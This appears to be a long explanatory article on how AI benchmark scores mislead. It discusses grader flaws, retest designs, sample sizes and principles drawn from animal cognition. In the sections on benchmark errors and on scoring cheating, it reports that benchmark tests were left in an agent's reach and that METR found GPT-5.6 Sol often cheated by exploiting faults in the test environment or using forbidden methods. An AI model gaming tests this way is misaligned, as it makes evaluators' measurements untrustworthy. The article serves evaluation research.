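One of the ten, τ-bench, includes airline requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed. The right result is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns an empty reply also passes. Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The 38% is better understood as a baseline, like a model's score when it sees the multiple-choice options but not the question. Zhu and colleagues call it an overestimate of 38%, but that is true only for the agent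 that did nothing, because an agent that looked up the rules and refused for the right reason deserved its credit.

KernelBench asks models to write fast programs for graphics chips. Its grader tested each program on random numbers, but always arranged them in the same shapes and memory layouts. Zhu and colleagues re-examined one published set of programs and found that the grader had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks, because the benchmark did not keep its tests out of the agent's reach.

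The same survey also found errors that lowered scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer, and some of its tasks involve live websites. After the benchmark came out, changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section. Zhu and colleagues say that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score by 28 points. But 13 out of 46 is 28%, so the score would fall that far only if the agent could otherwise have done all 13 tasks. Zhu and colleagues also cite a finding that graders' unstated assumptions about answer formats had lowered mathematics scores by 5.3%.

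### Passing the tests and satisfying a reviewer

A program can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 solutions written by AI. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

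The maintainers were imperfect graders too. When METR gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the automatic tests.

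Some rejections were for style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the solution broke other code or did not fix the fault. A pass on the automatic tests is a false positive if someone takes it to show that the code is ready to use, but not necessarily if they take it to show only that the model can find and repair the fault. METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on the models' ability, because each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style.

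The maintainers also reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, which counted tests that could reject a correct solution and looked where such tests were most likely to be. METR counted cases where a model wrote a correct solution and the tests rejected it. METR's rate of about 4% comes from only 27 problems, so it is also compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

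### Scoring a model that cheats

A grader also needs a rule for scoring a model that gets the expected result by forbidden means. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

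| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. That is the right rule for measuring how often a model completes tasks as instructed, but it can produce a false negative about ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the work. Counting cheating as success risks a false positive, because the model might have been unable to do the task without cheating. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most to the estimate. It would also overstate the ability of a model that cheated mainly on tasks it could not do, since its likely failures would not be counted.

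METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might give the same model a different time horizon. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

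## How to tell the two errors apart

METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol by changing only how it scored cheating. An evaluator can use a similar approach to find out which error a score contains, by changing something that should affect only slips, or only guesses, and measuring how much the score changes.

### Changing one error rate at a time

In the slip-and-guess equation, a score rises when the slip rate falls and drops when the guess rate falls. A tester can lower the slip rate by easing the format, for example by accepting an answer in any clear form or allowing more reasoning. The tester can lower the guess rate by writing new items without shortcuts. Neither change should affect the share of tasks the model is able to do, as long as the new items are as hard as the old ones.

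The hypothetical models A and B both scored 52%. A had the ability to do 60% of the tasks but slipped on 30% of those, while B had the ability to do 36% and never slipped. Each model also gave correct answers on a quarter of the tasks it lacked the ability to do. In the original example, they did so by guessing blindly among four options, which new questions would not prevent. Suppose instead that the models write out their answers and get that quarter right through memory and shortcuts. New questions can then bring the guess rate down to zero.

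| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 52% | 52% |
| Easier format | 70% | 52% |
| New items | 42% | 36% |
| Both changes | 60% | 36% |

The easier format raises A's score by 18 points and leaves B's unchanged, so only A had been failing items it had the ability to solve. The new items lower A's score by 10 points and B's by 16, so both models had been getting some answers right without having the ability being tested. With both changes, each score equals the model's ability.

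Making only one of the changes can give a less accurate estimate than making neither. The original score of 52% underestimates A's ability by 8 points. A sceptic who suspects memorised answers might change only the items and get 42%, which is 18 points too low. A defender who blames the format might change only that and get 70%, which is 10 points too high. Even if other researchers repeated both experiments and got the same results, the dispute would continue.

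The equation also predicts the fourth score from the other three:

both changes = easier format + new items − original

For A this gives 0.70 + 0.42 − 0.52 = 0.60, and for B it gives 0.52 + 0.36 − 0.52 = 0.36. If the measured score is clearly different, one of the changes probably had an unintended effect. But the check can fail to detect that the new items are simply harder. If B could solve only 30% of them, it would score 30% in either format, and the sum would also come to 30%. To detect a difference in difficulty, the tester has to compare how people, or models that have seen neither set, do on the old and new items.

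### How many items the retest needs

With few items, chance can hide a real difference or create a false one. The usual formula for the number of items per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores. The constants give a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding a real one. The formula assumes that each score comes from a separate sample of items.

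It takes about 110 items per condition to distinguish a score of 70% from one of 52%, but about 1,000 to distinguish 42% from 36%, because the second gap is a third as wide and the number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. A tester who gives A and B 100 new items each in the old format has only about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference, and may report that the models are equally able. If the format is changed as well, the scores are 60% and 36%, and about 65 items are enough.

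A tester would need about 390 items per condition to show that A's own score falls from 52% to 42%. Detecting a 10-point discrepancy between the predicted and actual fourth scores would take about 740 items per condition, because the prediction combines the random errors of three other scores.

A tester needs fewer questions if both formats use the same ones. A's answers would then change from wrong to right on about 18 questions in 100. If no answer changed for any other reason, about 43 questions would be enough to detect the slips. Real models' answers vary between runs, so the number needed is higher. Repeating each question helps to average out that variation, but asking 100 questions ten times is not equivalent to asking 1,000 different questions, because an unusually easy set stays easy however often the model answers it.

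### Nine diagnostic tests

Nine tests can help identify an error, including making the format easier and writing new items, but each can also mislead.

| Test | What the tester does | What the result suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier format | Removes a task demand | A higher score suggests earlier false negatives | The new format is easier to guess |
| New items | Replaces the questions and keeps the format | A lower score suggests earlier false positives | The new questions are harder |
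| Altered problems | Changes a detail so that a memorised answer is wrong | Giving the old answer suggests a false positive on the original | The change adds a task demand |
| Partial input | Withholds the question or another necessary part | A score well above chance shows that false positives are possible | The model works out the missing part, or uses the clue only when it has nothing else |
| Stated rule | Asks for the rule as well as the answer | A right answer with a bad rule suggests a false positive, and a wrong answer with a good rule suggests a false negative | The model used a different rule from the one it stated |
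| People under the same conditions | Gives people the same task, instructions and tools | If people who have the ability also fail, the model's failure may be a false negative | The test measures different things in people and models |
| Pattern of errors | Sorts the wrong answers by type | Errors that follow a task demand suggest false negatives, and errors that follow a familiar cue suggest false positives where the cue happens to work | The items with the heaviest demands are also the hardest |
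| Transfer | Gives a different task that needs the same ability | Success on only one task suggests a false positive there or a false negative on the other | The second task needs other abilities, or the model has practised it |
| Internal mechanisms | Records or changes activity inside the model | Better results after removing interference suggest a false negative, and reliance on stored answers suggests a false positive | The change pushes the model towards one answer |

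In Beger and colleagues' study, the stated-rule test pointed to false positives in o3's answers to text puzzles and false negatives in its answers to picture puzzles. A partial-input test may not need a powerful model, since *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features can predict benchmark answers.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) illustrates the reasoning behind the tests of altered problems and transfer with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on those of other instructors. The tutor begins to doubt that the student ever learned arithmetic, because understanding would be a poor explanation for those results. This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how good the other explanations are. If the other instructors had set their sums in Roman numerals, the student's failure would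 be much weaker evidence that he hadn't learned arithmetic.

Testers may create such a problem when they make tests harder as models improve. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) points out that test items become more complex as they become more adversarial, which adds task demands. It recommends that testers describe those demands and add control conditions to check whether a model can meet them. In the altered story about a transparent bag of popcorn, for instance, a control question could ask whether someone looking at the bag can see what is inside. A model that answers this correctly but still says the person expects chocolate has no difficulty with the word "transparent".

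Testers can also make a change that should affect neither error rate, such as reordering the answer options. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* mentions a study of 11 language models in which reordering could affect performance. If it changes a model's score by five points, a tester should hesitate to attribute a five-point drop on new items to memorisation.

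Reading the wrong answers takes little time and is often the best first step. Mitchell cites *Embers of autoregression*, which found that GPT-4 made more errors on otherwise equivalent tasks when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text. That pattern gives a tester reason to suspect that the model knows the procedure but makes mistakes when writing an unusual result. The same pattern would also appear if the model had no general procedure and did best where it had the most practice. Testing the model on entirely new tasks, some with likely answers and some with unlikely ones, would help to separate the two explanations.

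Studies of internal mechanisms could in principle settle more than tests of behaviour, but they need access to the model's internal activity, which developers of commercial models seldom give outsiders. They also need controls. If Kouwenhoven and colleagues had tested their change to OLMo 2's internal activity only on stories about true beliefs, it would have looked like proof of a hidden ability.

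*Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) recommends testing the same ability with several tasks and collecting several responses to each item. The tasks help most when they have different weaknesses. If a model fails five versions of a puzzle because all five require it to copy a long grid, the fifth failure adds almost no evidence to the first. A puzzle that tests the same ability but has a one-word answer would be more useful.

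Running many tests also makes a chance result more likely. If a tester runs nine independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). It is therefore safer to choose the main test in advance and treat surprising results from the others as hypotheses to check on new items.

### Help that gives away the answer

When testers look for hidden ability, the main risk is that help which removes a task demand can also supply the answer. Suppose B makes no slips, but a tester suspects that it has trouble writing out its answers and offers it two options for each question instead. B still does the 36% of tasks within its ability and gets a quarter of the rest from memory and shortcuts. It now also guesses half of what remains correctly, so its score rises from 52% to 76%, which is more than A scored with its easier format.

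The predicted fourth score would help only a little here. With two options and new items, B would score 68%, where the formula predicts 60%, and detecting that gap would take more than 1,000 items per condition. Giving the same help on tasks the model should fail is a check that needs far fewer items. The tester could ask B 20 questions about invented facts, with the invented answer as one of two options. B can't know any of these answers, but it will get about ten right by guessing. Correcting the 76% for a guess rate of one half, (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), brings the score back to 52%, so the options revealed no hidden ability.

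Hints, worked examples and tools can also give away answers, and no simple formula corrects for them. To check for this, the tester can give the same help to a weaker model known to lack the ability. If the weaker model's score also rises, the help is probably doing part of the task. A flat score is reassuring only if the weaker model could have used the help, because a model that can't follow instructions will gain nothing even from a hint that contains the whole solution.

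The tester can also replace the help with something similar that carries no information about the solution. For instance, the tester could replace worked examples with others in the same format that use a different rule. If these raise the score as much as the real examples do, the model probably needed help with the format. If only the real examples raise it, they may have taught the model the rule or reminded it of one it already knew. Changing the number of examples can give a further clue, since one example should be enough to show a format but may be too few to teach a rule.

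Whoever helps the model should not know the answers, for the same reason that Pfungst tested Clever Hans with questioners who did not know them. A tester who keeps rewording a prompt until the model succeeds may put the solution into the prompt without noticing. To prevent this, testers can develop the prompt on practice items and use it unchanged on a separate set. That set should differ from the practice items in more than details, because a harness built around familiar games can contain knowledge that also applies to similar games.

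When a model gets help with part of a task, the result can still be useful, but only as evidence about the part the model did itself. Pushkin and Abbé gave models a strategy for Checker Jumping, so the models' successes are evidence that they can carry out a strategy, but not that they can find one. Likewise, if a model fails a word problem but solves it after someone has turned it into an equation, it has shown that it can do some algebra. Its failure on the original problem is still evidence about how well it understands problems in words.

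### Principles from the study of children and animals

Psychologists have long had to interpret the successes and failures of subjects who can't explain themselves. *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) draws five principles from research on animals. Mitchell presented six principles, drawn from research on both animals and infants, in a 2025 lecture and published them in 2026 as *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*. She lists Rane and colleagues' paper as related work, so the overlap between the two sets is not independent confirmation.

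| Mitchell's principles | The closest principle in Rane and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other systems | No separate principle |
| Be sceptical of every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other explanations | Design control conditions with an adversarial attitude |
| Vary the test items to check robustness and generalisation | Establish robustness to variations in the items |
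| Be curious about the mechanisms behind performance | Keep claims about mechanism apart from claims about behaviour |
| Consider performance versus competence | Meet the system where it is, while noting its limitations |
| Analyse types of failure and embrace negative results | Look into types of failure instead of counting only successes and failures |

Mitchell illustrates the first principle with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all appear to be smiling. The monkey's expression is a sign of terror, and a program produces the robot's. An evaluator who similarly reads human qualities into fluent text may choose an exam made for people without asking whether it suits a machine.

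Sceptical controls are most needed when a subject does well, because a high score alone does not show how the subject solved the task. In a 1967 experiment that Rane and colleagues describe, chimpanzees saw a sample and then had to pick the matching item from several choices. They were right more than 90% of the time. Further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which item to choose in which situation, rather than learning to look for a match as a person would.

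A control may also introduce a new shortcut. To test whether macaques could judge the number of dots in an image, Brannon and Terrace first had to stop them from comparing the total dark area. When the researchers kept that area constant, images with more dots had smaller dots, so the animals could use dot size instead. The researchers ended up with seven sets of images, each of which ruled out a different way of succeeding without judging number. A new test set for language models may likewise remove one cue and add another, so a single new set rarely brings the guess rate to zero.

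The number of training items can affect which method a subject learns. Pigeons that practised a matching task with 24 images memorised individual associations, while those that practised with up to 768 learned a general rule. A tester who knew only that both groups had passed could not have predicted which would do well with a new image.

Rane and colleagues' most distinctive proposal is to say that a model has "functional theory of mind" when it passes a test of behaviour and its mechanism is unknown. The term parallels "functional teaching" in research on meerkats. Adult meerkats give their young injured prey, and do so less often as the young grow up. Researchers call this functional teaching because it has the effects of teaching, but nobody knows whether the adults have any idea of what the young know. The label "functional theory of mind" stops readers from inferring a humanlike mechanism,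 but it does not rule out a false positive about behaviour, since a model may pass one test by a shortcut and fail the next.

Mitchell supports the distinction between performance and competence with research on babies and hidden objects. Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Many later researchers thought that the babies knew but forgot to search or could not coordinate the movements. Rane and colleagues advise researchers who make such allowances to be adversarial towards theories and never towards the subject. They also recommend testing the same subject in both conditions where possible, since two dogs may salivate at different rates for reasons unrelated to an experiment. For models, that means comparing test formats within one model before comparing models.

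Both sets of principles can support opposite explanations of an error. Rane and colleagues endorse Morgan's canon, the rule that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a simpler one explains its behaviour. This rule protects against false positives. But a missing ability is often the simplest explanation of a failure, so the rule would encourage false negatives if researchers applied it without the principle of meeting the system where it is.

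Rane and colleagues applied their principles to transitive inference, the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". GPT-4o answered simple questions with three or four items perfectly. The researchers then told it how each item in a list of seven compared with its neighbours, and asked about every possible pair. The model got 97% right when the items were animals in their true order of size, 92% when they were random strings of characters, and 78% when the animals were in reverse order.

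In the last experiment, GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one and was told whether it was right, but was never told the order of the words. It mastered the neighbouring pairs within three to five trials each. On new pairs it scored 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Rane and colleagues conclude that it lacks a generalisable ability for transitive inference.

The order of the random strings could not have been in GPT-4o's training data, so its 92% on them is some evidence of inference, unless it simply chose the string that appeared earlier in the prompt. It did worse on the reversed animals, probably because the stated order conflicted with what it had learned about real animals. The last experiment removed three things at once: the word "bigger", the complete list and any statement that the words had an order. A tester could restore them one at a time, beginning with a sentence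 explaining that the words are ranked. If that sentence alone raised the score, GPT-4o could make the inference but had not done so without being told about the ranking.

Rane and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors on the lists and found that it did better on pairs that were further apart. People, pigeons and macaques show the same effect. This is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since many methods that represent order imprecisely would confuse neighbouring items most often.

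In her sixth principle, Mitchell asks researchers to value experiments that fail to confirm a hypothesis. She reports that AI conferences often dismiss repetitions of earlier work as "incremental". If journals and conferences prefer surprising successes, false positives will spread.

### Google DeepMind's testing protocol

In Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol for organising a large set of tests. Testers first give the system many tasks for each of the ten faculties, then give the same tasks to a broad sample of adults, and finally plot where the system falls within the human range for each faculty.

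Each task should isolate a particular ability, which makes a failure easier to interpret. Tasks should also be unpublished and vary in format and difficulty, and some should be easy for people but hard for AI systems. An outside party should audit the tasks and the results. Neither Mitchell's principles nor those of Rane and colleagues include such an audit. It matters most when the tester has a stake in the result, as OpenAI did when it chose the memory settings for its own model.

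Burnell and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty. The tasks may be too similar or have poor prompts, they may fail to isolate the intended ability, and the system may give different answers from run to run. More runs reduce only the last. A confidence interval computed from repeated runs can therefore be narrow even when contamination or an unsuitable format has made the score wrong.

Unlike a pass mark, the human sample shows how a system compares with people. A system that beats the median on all ten faculties does at least as well as half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile does at least as well as almost everyone in it. But Sühr and colleagues' objection to measuring machines on a human scale applies here too. It is safer to use the comparison to judge a task's difficulty than to treat a model's percentile as its level of intelligence.

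The protocol has no separate step for finding out why a system got its score, but its unpublished tasks, given in strict and easy formats, already cover two of the four conditions in the retest. Testers could add published tasks of equal difficulty to cover the other two, then report the four scores separately. Averaging the scores, as the simplest version of the protocol allows, would lose the information needed to tell A from B.

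### What a report of a score should state

A report should first state the conclusion the score is meant to support. It should then identify the model version, the prompt, the harness, the tools, the reasoning budget and the number of attempts allowed. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much one of these can affect the result.

Readers also need to know how the grader works, how often reviewers found its answers wrong and how it treats cheating. A score is easier to judge when the report also gives results for blind guessing, a model that sees only part of the input and, for agents, a program that does nothing. If the report compares the model with people, it should say who they were, what preparation they had and whether they used the same tools. It should also give the number of items and runs and describe any search for contamination, even if the search found nothing.

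An average score doesn't show how hard the tasks were. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports results on a test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which uses those results to infer something about the system. A performance-oriented report might state that a model solved 80% of a set of mazes, while a capability-oriented one might state the largest maze that it reliably solves. Adding easy mazes changes the percentage but shouldn't change the largest size. Capability-oriented evaluation takes more work, because the tester has to know what makes a maze hard for the model, and the number of dead ends may matter more than size.

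Burden also argues that people test a system to predict how it will do later. Which of A's four scores a reader needs therefore depends on how they plan to use A. A report based on 500 new items in the easier format could put A's ability at 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 64%. But a company that will give A new problems and reject any answer in the wrong format should expect a score of about 42%, unless it changes the format.
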